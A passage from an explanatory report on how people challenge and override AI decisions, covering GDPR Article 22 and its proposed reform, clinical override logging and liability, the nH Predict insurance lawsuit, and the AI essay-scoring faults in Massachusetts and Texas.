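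When the radiologist makes an independent decision, the patient has already received much of what Article 22 offers, because a competent person has examined her case. She also gets this protection before the result takes effect, which is better than getting it after a complaint. But she has not had a chance to respond. A reviewer under Article 22 hears the patient's objections before deciding, and might learn of an old injury that explains a mark on the scan. A radiologist reading the scan for the first time may not know about that injury.

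She still has some general rights. The GDPR lets her obtain her personal data, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that patients can get a first copy of their medical records free of charge. She can also seek a second opinion or complain under national health law. Even if she uses these rights, she may not learn what the software contributed.

The student is better placed, but she could also lose her right to an explanation if the examiner marked the essay without seeing the AI's score. The school would then have a good argument that it had not based its decision on the AI output. She would have little need for an explanation of the AI, though she might still want one from the examiner.

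The boundary produces stranger results when people review only some outputs. Suppose an EU exam board followed Texas and had people mark only the essays that its engine scored with low confidence. Students scored only by the engine could have Article 22 rights, while the others would not, though they would have had a human marker.

A pilot like Utah's shows more clearly why the law draws the boundary where it does. Article 22 would not apply while doctors approve every prescription renewal in advance. Once they check renewals only afterwards, each renewal would take effect as a solely automated decision, and patients would gain the right to contest it. The right to contest under Article 22 is thus a substitute for missing oversight. This works poorly for people who need both, for example because the overseer has the same incomplete information as the machine.

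### The proposed changes to Article 22

The EU has not amended Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act amendments that took effect in July, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 to state when organisations may take solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

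Member states shared some of that concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies the exception for contracts. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the draft, the organisation should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

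At present, students at a private online university could argue that automated grading is not necessary, because lecturers could mark their work instead. That argument would fail under the June wording. Students would keep the right to contest their marks, so the change would mainly make automated grading easier to introduce.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which it can negotiate with the member states. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 remains the law.

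### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent for most solely automated decisions. They must instead tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

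These safeguards apply even when a law authorises the decision. A pupil at a UK state school would therefore have a clearer right to contest a fully automated mark than a pupil in an EU country whose national law had weak safeguards. Ofqual separately insists on human judgement in GCSE and A level marking, so fully automated marks should not occur in those exams. The UK kept its restrictions on automated decisions using health data close to the old ones, so a hospital could not automate scan reports as freely as a company could automate a loan decision.

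The UK Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. That should stop an organisation from avoiding the safeguards by having someone sign off decisions without reviewing them. The paradox remains, though, because a patient whose radiologist takes a real part in the decision still has no right to contest it under these articles.

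Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, Senate Bill 24-205, would instead have covered decisions in which AI was a substantial factor, even if a human also took part. After an adverse decision, people would have received the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

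The replacement law also covers decisions that an automated system materially influences, and it keeps a right to correct data and ask for human review. But organisations have to offer that review only to the extent commercially reasonable, which lets them refuse in some cases. As of December 2026, nobody in Colorado can use the rights in either law yet.

Colorado's approach would give more people a right to review than Article 22 does, but it concerns decisions about access to things such as education, employment and health care, or about their cost and terms. A university applicant rejected by an AI-based process fits this description well, but a pupil with a low essay mark or a patient with a doubtful scan may not.

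### The case for a general right to contest

The EU has already given platform workers, such as delivery riders, a right to challenge automated decisions even when a human is involved. Dirutigliano and Baldini say the Platform Work Directive provides a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. The right covers decisions that automated systems take or support, and platforms must answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A rider could therefore challenge an AI-supported decision to suspend an account, while a patient has no equivalent right over an AI-supported diagnosis.

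A general right to challenge would extend this approach to every significant decision that AI influences. It would remove the incentive to add a token reviewer, and people would no longer have to prove how much a decision relied on AI. It would also let reviewers hear from the person affected, who knows most about any missing context.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues on political grounds that even an accurate system can lack legitimacy, meaning the belief among those subject to power that others exercise it rightfully. Abiri therefore wants accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress, with published timelines and remedies that correct the underlying rule as well as the individual result. For instance, if a student showed that a grading engine had misread a valid essay structure, the exam board would have to look for other essays the engine had misread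 in the same way.

Abiri draws on research finding that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities explain them and listen. This supports the argument that a right to contest decisions increases acceptance, but it does not show that reviews find errors, because a courteous reviewer who upheld every wrong mark might also increase acceptance.

A sceptic could also ask why the right should depend on whether AI was used. A tired examiner can mark an essay as badly as a machine can, and people can already appeal many exam marks and insurance refusals, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The best reason to treat AI differently is scale, because a fault in a scoring engine can affect a whole country's essays, while one examiner's mistake may affect a few hundred. This supports Abiri's proposal to correct the rule as well as the result. But where a good general appeal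 procedure exists, extending it may be simpler than creating a second one for AI.

The most obvious objection is cost, which depends on how many people use the right. Suppose a machine scores 100,000 essays that would each take a human ten minutes to mark, or about 16,700 hours in total. If 3% of students contested their marks and two examiners reread each contested essay, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, or 6% of that time. If 30% contested, the reviews would take 10,000 hours and use up most of the time saved by machine scoring. However, an exam board that expects so many challenges has reason to doubt its scoring system.

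Delay is a stronger objection in hospitals. While a radiologist rereads a contested scan, patients who never complained wait longer for their first results. Urgent treatment also cannot wait for an appeal. Colorado's 2024 law would have allowed organisations to withhold an appeal when it was not in the person's best interest, for instance when delay might endanger life or safety. A hospital could treat first and review afterwards, but that would not help someone who objects to the treatment itself.

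People may also use the right strategically. Good examiners often differ by a mark or two, so if a review could only raise marks, every student just below a grade boundary would have a reason to request one. Massachusetts discourages this by allowing the new score to be lower. But this risk also deters cautious students whose marks are wrong, and they may most need a low-risk way to object.

People can also misuse explanations. A student who learns that the engine rewards long sentences can write longer sentences without writing better essays. In the EU, the Council's June draft addresses a different abuse. It would treat requests for personal data as excessive if they are made in bad faith, for example to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. Organisations could then charge for such requests or refuse them.

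A school can avoid much of the difficulty of explaining the engine's mark by offering to have a person mark the work afresh. The school would not have to disclose how the engine awards marks, and the student would need only a reason to doubt the result. Similarly, a patient could ask for another radiologist to read the scan without the software's annotations, and the hospital would not first have to explain the 87%.

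## How are AI outputs overridden and challenged in health care?

When an AI output in a hospital is wrong, a clinician usually has the first chance to correct it, often before the patient knows about it. Patients can object later, but mostly through procedures that hospitals and courts designed for disputes about doctors. In the US, the best figures on challenges come from health insurance, where patients appeal insurers' refusals to pay for care.

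### From the alert to the safety committee

An algorithm from a clinical trial called PRECISE identifies patients with serious infections who may be more likely to survive if they receive a balanced crystalloid instead of normal saline. Both fluids contain salts, but those in the balanced crystalloid are closer to the salts in blood. If an intensive care doctor orders saline for one of these patients, an alert prompts the doctor to change the order. Darla and colleagues showed mock versions of this alert to 11 clinicians in Atlanta, and seven preferred recommendations that linked to the evidence.

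If the doctor sees no reason against balanced crystalloids, she accepts the alert and the order changes. But suppose the patient also has a head injury. Balanced crystalloids can worsen brain swelling, and the algorithm may not account for that risk. The doctor keeps the saline and gives "head injury" as her reason, so the override is recorded.

The log should let someone reconstruct the event later. It should record the time, the software version, the data the algorithm used, its recommendation, the doctor's response and reason, and the fluid the patient actually received. Without a record of the fluid given, the log would not show when a doctor accepted the alert but changed the order back an hour later. The recorded reasons can be unreliable, because a busy doctor may click the first item on a list just to close the alert.

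A safety committee of clinicians and technical staff then reviews the log. If it finds a dozen overrides that mention head injuries, the hospital can stop the alert from appearing for those patients. If many doctors write that the patient had already received the fluid, the alert is arriving too late, and retraining the algorithm would not help.

An AI output can be overridden or challenged only if it reaches someone who can judge it. In Utah's prescription pilot, the doctor who first prescribed a drug gets no alert when the AI renews it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

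### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of outputs that overseers replace or reverse. A hospital can easily calculate it from the log, but hospitals with the same rate can differ greatly in how well they oversee the AI. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100, a rate of 10%. Doctors at the first hospital reject 80 wrong recommendations and 20 good ones, which leaves 40 bad decisions. Doctors at the second reject 10 wrong ones and 90 good ones, which leaves 180. If the second hospital had accepted every recommendation, it would have made only 100 bad decisions.

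Research on older, rule-based drug alerts shows why the reasons for overrides matter. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged only about half of them appropriate. Careless doctors and useless alerts each explained part of the override rate, which a manager could not have known from the rate alone.

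Changes in the override rate are more useful than the rate alone. A jump after a software update suggests that something has gone wrong, and a large difference between two wards using the same tool gives the committee a reason to visit both. A rate near zero may mean only that staff have stopped checking the tool's outputs.

An override log also omits errors that clinicians accepted and alerts that the software should have raised but did not. To find these, the committee has to compare the software's outputs for a sample of all patients with what later happened to them.

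### What the clinician risks legally

In the US, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the clinician fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably competent clinician would have done) and that this caused harm. A clinician can't defend a claim just by showing that they followed an AI system, and overriding one isn't automatically negligent.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, considers when doctors are liable for following or rejecting AI advice. If an AI system recommends a drug dose far above the usual one, a doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient is likely to be liable, because the dose was not standard. A doctor who rejects it and gives the usual dose is probably safe, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient. The law therefore encourages doctors to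 use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up much of the benefit of a system that is sometimes better than standard practice. The standard may change as more doctors come to rely on AI.

Jurors may be more likely to side against a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI finding. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. When AI had also missed the bleed, about 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI.

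These participants read short descriptions rather than sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, so the percentages are not predictions of trial outcomes. But a radiologist who believes the percentages has a reason to accept AI marks they doubt, since an unnecessary follow-up scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. That would lower the override rate without making the AI more accurate. Logging a specific reason for rejecting a mark gives the radiologist some protection, because it shows that they considered the mark.

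Hospitals can be liable for their staff's negligence, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume that a product is defective when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, which could help patients who cannot examine an algorithm.

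### What a patient can do

A patient's options for challenging an AI output depend on what the hospital tells her. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that hospitals should tell patients not only that they use AI, but also where it enters their care, which decisions it can influence, and which remain under human control. Two Texas laws passed in 2025 require health care providers to tell patients about certain uses of AI, including in diagnosis, but many other US states have no such rule.

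The gap can be wider where AI replaces scarce specialists. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe software in Tanzania that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can work without a trained reader on site. They write that patients do not learn that AI read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software misses the disease, the patient may go home untreated and infect others. They describe similar gaps in Zambian eye and tuberculosis screening and in Ghanaian symptom chatbots. Their evidence comes from published studies and guides to using the software, not interviews with patients, so some clinics may tell patients more than these documents suggest.

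A patient who knows that AI was used can ask for a second human opinion, ideally from a doctor who has seen neither the AI output nor the first doctor's conclusion. Hospitals can use existing review procedures for this instead of creating a special one for AI. In England, for instance, Martha's Rule lets hospital patients and their families request an urgent review by a different clinical team if they fear that the patient is getting worse. A family could use it when a monitoring system shows low risk but the patient looks very ill.

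For less urgent problems, US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, must have a grievance procedure and answer complaints in writing. Under federal privacy law, patients can also ask a provider to correct their medical record. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Correcting or disputing the record matters if a wrong AI-generated note could mislead the next doctor or AI system.

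A lawsuit is the slowest option and requires an injury. If a nurse catches a wrong output before it harms the patient, the patient has no grounds to sue, although the safety committee may need to know about the case.

### Ploug and Holm's case for refusing AI

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm give three arguments for allowing patients to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning altogether.

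One reason to refuse AI in health care is that doctors help patients work out what they want. A person with prostate cancer may have to weigh a longer life against the risk of incontinence, and may discover what matters most only by talking it over. A system that ranks treatments has already given these outcomes some weight. This is a good reason to refuse an AI treatment plan, but a weaker one to refuse software that only marks a scan before the doctor and patient talk.

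Ploug and Holm next argue that AI systems can be biased and opaque, so a patient may be unable to tell whether a system works well for people like her. Doctors can be biased and hard to understand too. But a patient can question a doctor or find another one, whereas hospitals across a country may all use the same software. The argument is weaker if good evidence shows that the system is accurate for her group.

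Third, a patient might reasonably worry that widespread use of AI will erode doctors' skills or make health care dependent on a few companies, and might not want to contribute to that. This argument would justify refusing even a system that was better than any doctor. One refusal will hardly change the health system, but patients can already refuse effective treatments for personal reasons, and hospitals do not normally make them prove that refusing will achieve anything.

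### Refusal without an alternative

A right to refuse AI may be worth little if the only alternative is no diagnosis. Yu objects that such a right "is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists". At a Tanzanian clinic with no radiologist, a patient who refuses the software may get no reading. Even in a rich country, the alternative may be a much longer wait, and that option may disappear as staff lose practice in working without AI.

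The objection is correct about the practical value of a right to refuse AI, but it doesn't justify denying patients that right. A hospital that lets patients refuse must also offer an alternative, which is much harder for some providers than others. A radiologist who already reads every scan can read one with the software switched off. A clinic without a radiologist could send disputed X-rays to one elsewhere, or offer a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It would be unreasonable to expect every clinic to keep a complete second service for the few patients who refuse.

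Where there is no alternative to AI, staff should at least say so before the patient decides, and explain what refusing would mean. They can also offer a human check afterwards, which needs a specialist only for the patients who ask. This lets patients contest the AI's output rather than refuse its use, so it won't satisfy someone who objects to AI on principle, but it protects against many of the errors that other patients fear.

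Yu also notes cases where a simple rule about refusal fails. In an emergency, explaining the choice could delay treatment. An unconscious patient cannot choose, and a teenager may welcome AI that a parent distrusts. Yu suggests strengthening safeguards as the AI's authority and the potential harm increase, but does not say who should prevail when a family disagrees.

### Four things a patient should be able to contest

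In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm argue that patients who have received an AI diagnosis should be able to contest it effectively, and that this requires information about four aspects of the system. The table gives example questions for a patient whose diagnosis relied on skin cancer software.

| What the patient can contest | A question she might ask | What could follow |
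|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Did it use an old photograph, or health records I consider private? | A new photograph, or a diagnosis without those records |
| Bias | Did its makers test it on skin as dark as mine? | A biopsy or a specialist's examination |
| Performance | How often does it miss melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer? | A second test if the risk is too high for her |
| Division of labour | Did a dermatologist look at the photograph, or only at the result? | An independent human reading |

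Ploug and Holm derive 13 information requirements from these four aspects. None requires the hospital to explain every step of the algorithm's calculation, so they consider contestability less demanding than many definitions of explainability. They therefore argue that contestability need not force hospitals to choose simpler, less accurate systems. They also deny that it holds AI to a higher standard than doctors, since patients can reasonably question a doctor's information, prejudices and record too.

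Most of this information describes the system, not the individual diagnosis. A patient who learns that software misses 5% of melanomas still doesn't know whether it missed hers, but the figure can justify another test, which may settle the question. The division of labour is perhaps the most useful of the four to ask about, because she can learn whether a second opinion would be the first examination of the evidence by a person.

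In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), the World Health Organization says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, and that people harmed by decisions based on algorithms should have effective ways to question those decisions and obtain redress. The guidance is not binding, so a patient needs national law or a hospital policy to enforce it.

### The FDA's test and later monitoring

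The FDA regulates much medical AI in the US as a medical device, but since 2016 federal law has excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, and must give its recommendations to health professionals, not patients. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

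Under FDA guidance, developers can meet this last condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. Emergency alerts are unlikely to meet it, because clinicians have no time to review the explanation. Lung nodule software remains a device however well its maker explains it, because it analyses images. In January 2026, the agency said it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

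If software qualifies for the exclusion, the FDA does not review it before sale and relies on clinicians instead, on the theory that they can spot bad advice. The software must allow clinicians to check the basis of a recommendation, but it can qualify even if they are too busy to do so.

When AI counts as a medical device, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The maker describes its planned updates and how it will test them, and can then make those updates without applying again. Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Hospitals must report such deaths to both the FDA and the maker. They must also report such injuries, normally to the maker.

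These reports are poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline in a device's performance. A doctor who sees a tumour on a later scan may never suspect that software contributed to missing it earlier, and so would not report the device. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, including how to detect drift.

### Discrimination and denials of care

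A federal rule from 2024 prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include simple scoring charts as well as AI. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Patients can complain to the federal health department's civil rights office. The rule does not help someone whose output was wrong for reasons other than discrimination. The duty to look for risky tools covers only those that use the listed traits as inputs, so a hospital could overlook a tool that uses postcodes or past spending and still disadvantages one racial group.

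Several states regulate how insurers use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and must not base its determination solely on group data. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, also requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Arizona's wording protects better against a doctor who signs hundreds of denials without reading them, though a regulator would still have to find out what the doctor did.

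These laws reserve the decision for a clinician, but that clinician works for the insurer or its contractor. The patient's own doctor may disagree but cannot override the AI or the insurer, so the doctor and patient have to appeal.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise use the government's Medicare plan. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are now suing the insurer, its parent company UnitedHealth Group and a subsidiary, naviHealth.

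The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and told staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Staff who departed from the predictions allegedly faced discipline or dismissal. If so, they had formal authority to override the algorithm but little freedom to do so. The complaint also alleges that staff refused to give patients and doctors the nH Predict reports, calling them proprietary.

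The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that this makes wrongful denials profitable. As Potter points out, the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, although it is often called the algorithm's error rate. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some may win because they send in new medical records. The source that the complaint cites for the 0.2% is about a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

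Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, though still unusual. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the US health policy research group KFF, reports that patients or providers appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve care in advance. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. KFF's later analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, gives a lower reversal rate of 67%.

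The US health department's inspector general examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients appealed 18% of denials and that insurers reversed 95% of the denials that patients appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 180 and won about 171. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all denials were wrong. The true share could be far higher, but it is unknown because nobody reconsidered the other 820.

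The reversal rate for naviHealth's denials was 97%. The company handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers that did the work themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. The inspector general did not examine whether nH Predict had influenced any of these decisions, so the figures are evidence of poor initial reviews but don't show that the algorithm was faulty. In MedCity News (2026), an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage called the data outdated and said that plans had since removed more than 15% of their advance approval requirements in the programme.

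UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the company described nH Predict as merely a guide, and in court it denied using the tool at all, perhaps meaning that it did not use the tool to decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also rejects the claims about reversal rates and discipline. A letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) notes that UnitedHealthcare and other insurers all insisted that humans made every final denial. But the subcommittee's earlier investigation had documented ways employees may have felt pressure to follow the machine's recommendations.

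Federal rules already limit how Medicare Advantage insurers may use such a tool. A physician or other suitable health professional must review denials based on medical necessity. Under 2024 guidance, insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they cannot end care based on the prediction alone. One of the disputed facts is whether UnitedHealth ended care this way.

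The plaintiffs can proceed with two of their seven claims. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. The same principle would probably prevent Medicare Advantage members in California from relying on Senate Bill 1120. The remaining claims, for breach of contract and of the duty to act in good faith, survived because the insurance documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court can compare that promise with what the company did.

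The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal. The plaintiffs allege that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial, and that the company paid the few who came close to the final level so that no case could reach a court. At this stage the judge had to assume these allegations were true, and found that they would make the appeals futile. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients win an appeal and are then denied again.

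In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group*, they include records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. In September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains that the amendment concerns the claim that members overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth wants to argue that a court cannot award damages that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator.

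As of that September ruling, the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients in a class action, or whether any of their allegations were true. Potter reports that Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, and that Cigna faces one over a different system that allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. Even if Lokken's estate wins, the verdict may not establish how accurate nH Predict was, because the surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinicians would decide. UnitedHealth could have broken that promise even if the algorithm was accurate.

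## How are AI outputs overridden and challenged in education?

In a hospital, a clinician normally sees an AI output before acting on it. In American state testing, a machine's score often becomes the pupil's result without anyone reading the essay, so most corrections come after someone notices that a score looks wrong. England does not allow essays to be scored without a human reader in its main exams. Schools and universities also use software that flags possible cheating, and a flagged student may then have to answer an accusation of cheating.

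### The Massachusetts scoring fault

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' MCAS essays did not match their preliminary scores. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

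Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state education department blamed a temporary technical issue, resolved in early August, for wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The department asked its testing contractor, Cognia, to investigate and make sure that the affected essays were rescored. It gave these figures after a television station, NBC10, reported the fault. The department said the issue affected one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts averages nearly ten per district.

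About 0.2% of essays were affected, which is a low error rate for any kind of marking, but a single error could be large. Essays in grades 3 to 5 earn up to four points for developing ideas and three for correct English, so the Lowell essay's zero meant that the pupil got no credit for either.

### Why the 10% check may have missed it

Humans check 10% of essays to find discrepancies between human and machine scores. If the state chose that 10% at random, about 140 of the roughly 1,400 essays affected by the fault should have reached a human scorer, and the chance that none did is effectively zero (0.9¹⁴⁰⁰). Yet the department said it learned of the fault during the period when districts can report problems with preliminary results.

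Perhaps people read some of the faulty essays, but the check measured only average agreement between human and machine. A 10% sample would contain 75,000 essays, and two competent scorers often differ by a point. Another 140 disagreements would barely change the average. To catch the Lowell essay, someone would have had to review each large gap, such as a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a person.

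Another possibility is that the 10% was not a random sample. Rhode Island uses the same tests and contractor, and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) states that its scoring procedures were identical to those in Massachusetts unless noted. In Rhode Island, the engine's score was final for the 90% of essays it scored with the most confidence. Expert human scorers decided the final score for the other 10%. This design produced no pairs of human and machine scores, so nobody could use it to measure how often the two agreed.

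If Massachusetts did the same, that would largely resolve the puzzle. A person gave the final score to every essay in the 10%, so an engine fault could affect only the essays that nobody read. The engine has low confidence in essays that fall between two score points, and a technical fault that gives a good essay a zero would not necessarily make it look borderline.

This explanation is an inference, and it conflicts with the state's own account. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes the 10% as a "read-behind", in which a person scores an essay that the machine has already scored. That would create pairs of human and machine scores, which did not exist in Rhode Island. The description does resemble Rhode Island's procedure in 2024, when a different company's engine scored every essay and people independently scored 10% of them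 as a check, according to the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2024 RICAS Technical Report*. The Massachusetts description may be out of date, or the two states may have used different procedures in 2025.

The change of engine is another reason for a random check. The new scoring company, Measurement Incorporated, had tested its engine on about 300 human-scored answers per question before using it. The engine only just passed on one grade 8 question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with human scorers was 0.094 lower than their agreement with each other, and the largest gap allowed was 0.1.

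During live scoring, the company secretly mixed answers with known scores into the human scorers' work at a rate of 5% to find anyone whose marking had drifted. The quality checks that Rhode Island lists for the engine do not include a similar test. If the company had added test essays to the engine's work at the same rate, a fault that struck 0.19% of essays at random would have hit about 70 of the test essays. Staff would have known the right scores, so a 0 in place of a 6 would have been obvious.

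Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score only 10% of essays might not be enough for high-stakes tests. But doubling that to 20% would do little good if the engine still chose the essays based on its own confidence. It might be better to have a person read every essay of reasonable length that gets a zero.

### Why a teacher may not catch the next fault

The Lowell teacher had not been assigned to oversee the engine and was not the person whose score was wrong. Massachusetts allows formal score appeals only in grade 10, where a person also scores every essay. Pupils in the lower grades have no formal appeal and less human scoring, so they depend much more on an attentive teacher.

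Teachers have limited time to report a problem. Massachusetts DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* lists 5 to 10 August, in the middle of the school holidays, as the 2026 window for reporting discrepancies. Families could not see results in the online portal until 14 August, so if a parent first noticed a strange score there, the school could no longer report it within that window.

From 2027, pupils in grades 3 to 5 will write "extended responses" of one or two paragraphs instead of essays. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised MCAS Grades 3–8 ELA Tests*, a combination of people and computers will score these answers, but the state will not release individual pupils' responses. Teachers of these grades will therefore also lose the evidence that exposed the 2025 fault. They could see that a good writer got a zero but could not read what the pupil wrote.

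### More human scoring in Texas and New Jersey

New Jersey planned to have people score a larger share of the writing in its new state tests in 2026. GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that the contractor, Cambium, assumed in its proposal that 25% of responses would go to human scorers. The year before, about 90% of essays had received only a machine score.

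| Test | Writing that people score | How it reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | 10% of essays | As a check on the machine's score, according to the state, or because the engine has low confidence, if the state follows Rhode Island |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | All essays | Every essay gets one human and one machine score |
| Texas | About a quarter of responses | The engine has low confidence or flags the response as unusual |
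| New Jersey, 2026 | About 25% of responses (expected) | The system flags a response as "unusual" or "borderline" |

In both Texas and New Jersey, a wrong score can still go without human review if the machine is confident in it, even when people review a quarter of the writing rather than a tenth. New Jersey had a stronger safeguard in about 2016, when one person and one machine scored every piece of writing and a second person read it if the two scores differed widely. That system would have caught a 0 that should have been a 6, but it saved far less human work.

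The Texas Education Agency also tested its engine on a random sample of responses from the spring 2024 tests. It found that the engine met all its performance criteria on the full sample but did poorly on responses it scored with low confidence. The agency took this as evidence that the engine was sending the right responses to people. A random sample can support that conclusion because it includes responses the engine scored with high confidence. It can still miss a brief fault, or one confined to a small group of pupils.

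### What rescored exams can show

Texas lets school districts and parents ask for a human to rescore a test. In 2025 Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% came back with higher scores. Statewide, districts and parents had submitted about 21,600 reading tests by late July, and the scores on 28% of those had changed. The Dallas superintendent said the results affected trust in the system.

As with the insurance appeals, these percentages are not an error rate, because districts pick the tests whose scores they expect to go up, such as a strong writer's test with a low score. The state also charges $50 for each test whose score stays the same, which gives districts a financial reason to be selective. At that price, the unchanged tests in Dallas would have cost the district about $176,000.

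The 2026 figures fit this explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that requests rose to 64,489 and that about 21% of them, more than 13,300, led to higher scores. If districts had already sent their most promising cases in 2025, a much larger batch would contain a larger share of weak ones. The engine may also have improved, but these figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

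Rescoring also counts only the errors that made a score too low, because Texas does not let a score fall on review. Even an engine that gave too many points as often as too few would therefore seem to mark too harshly.

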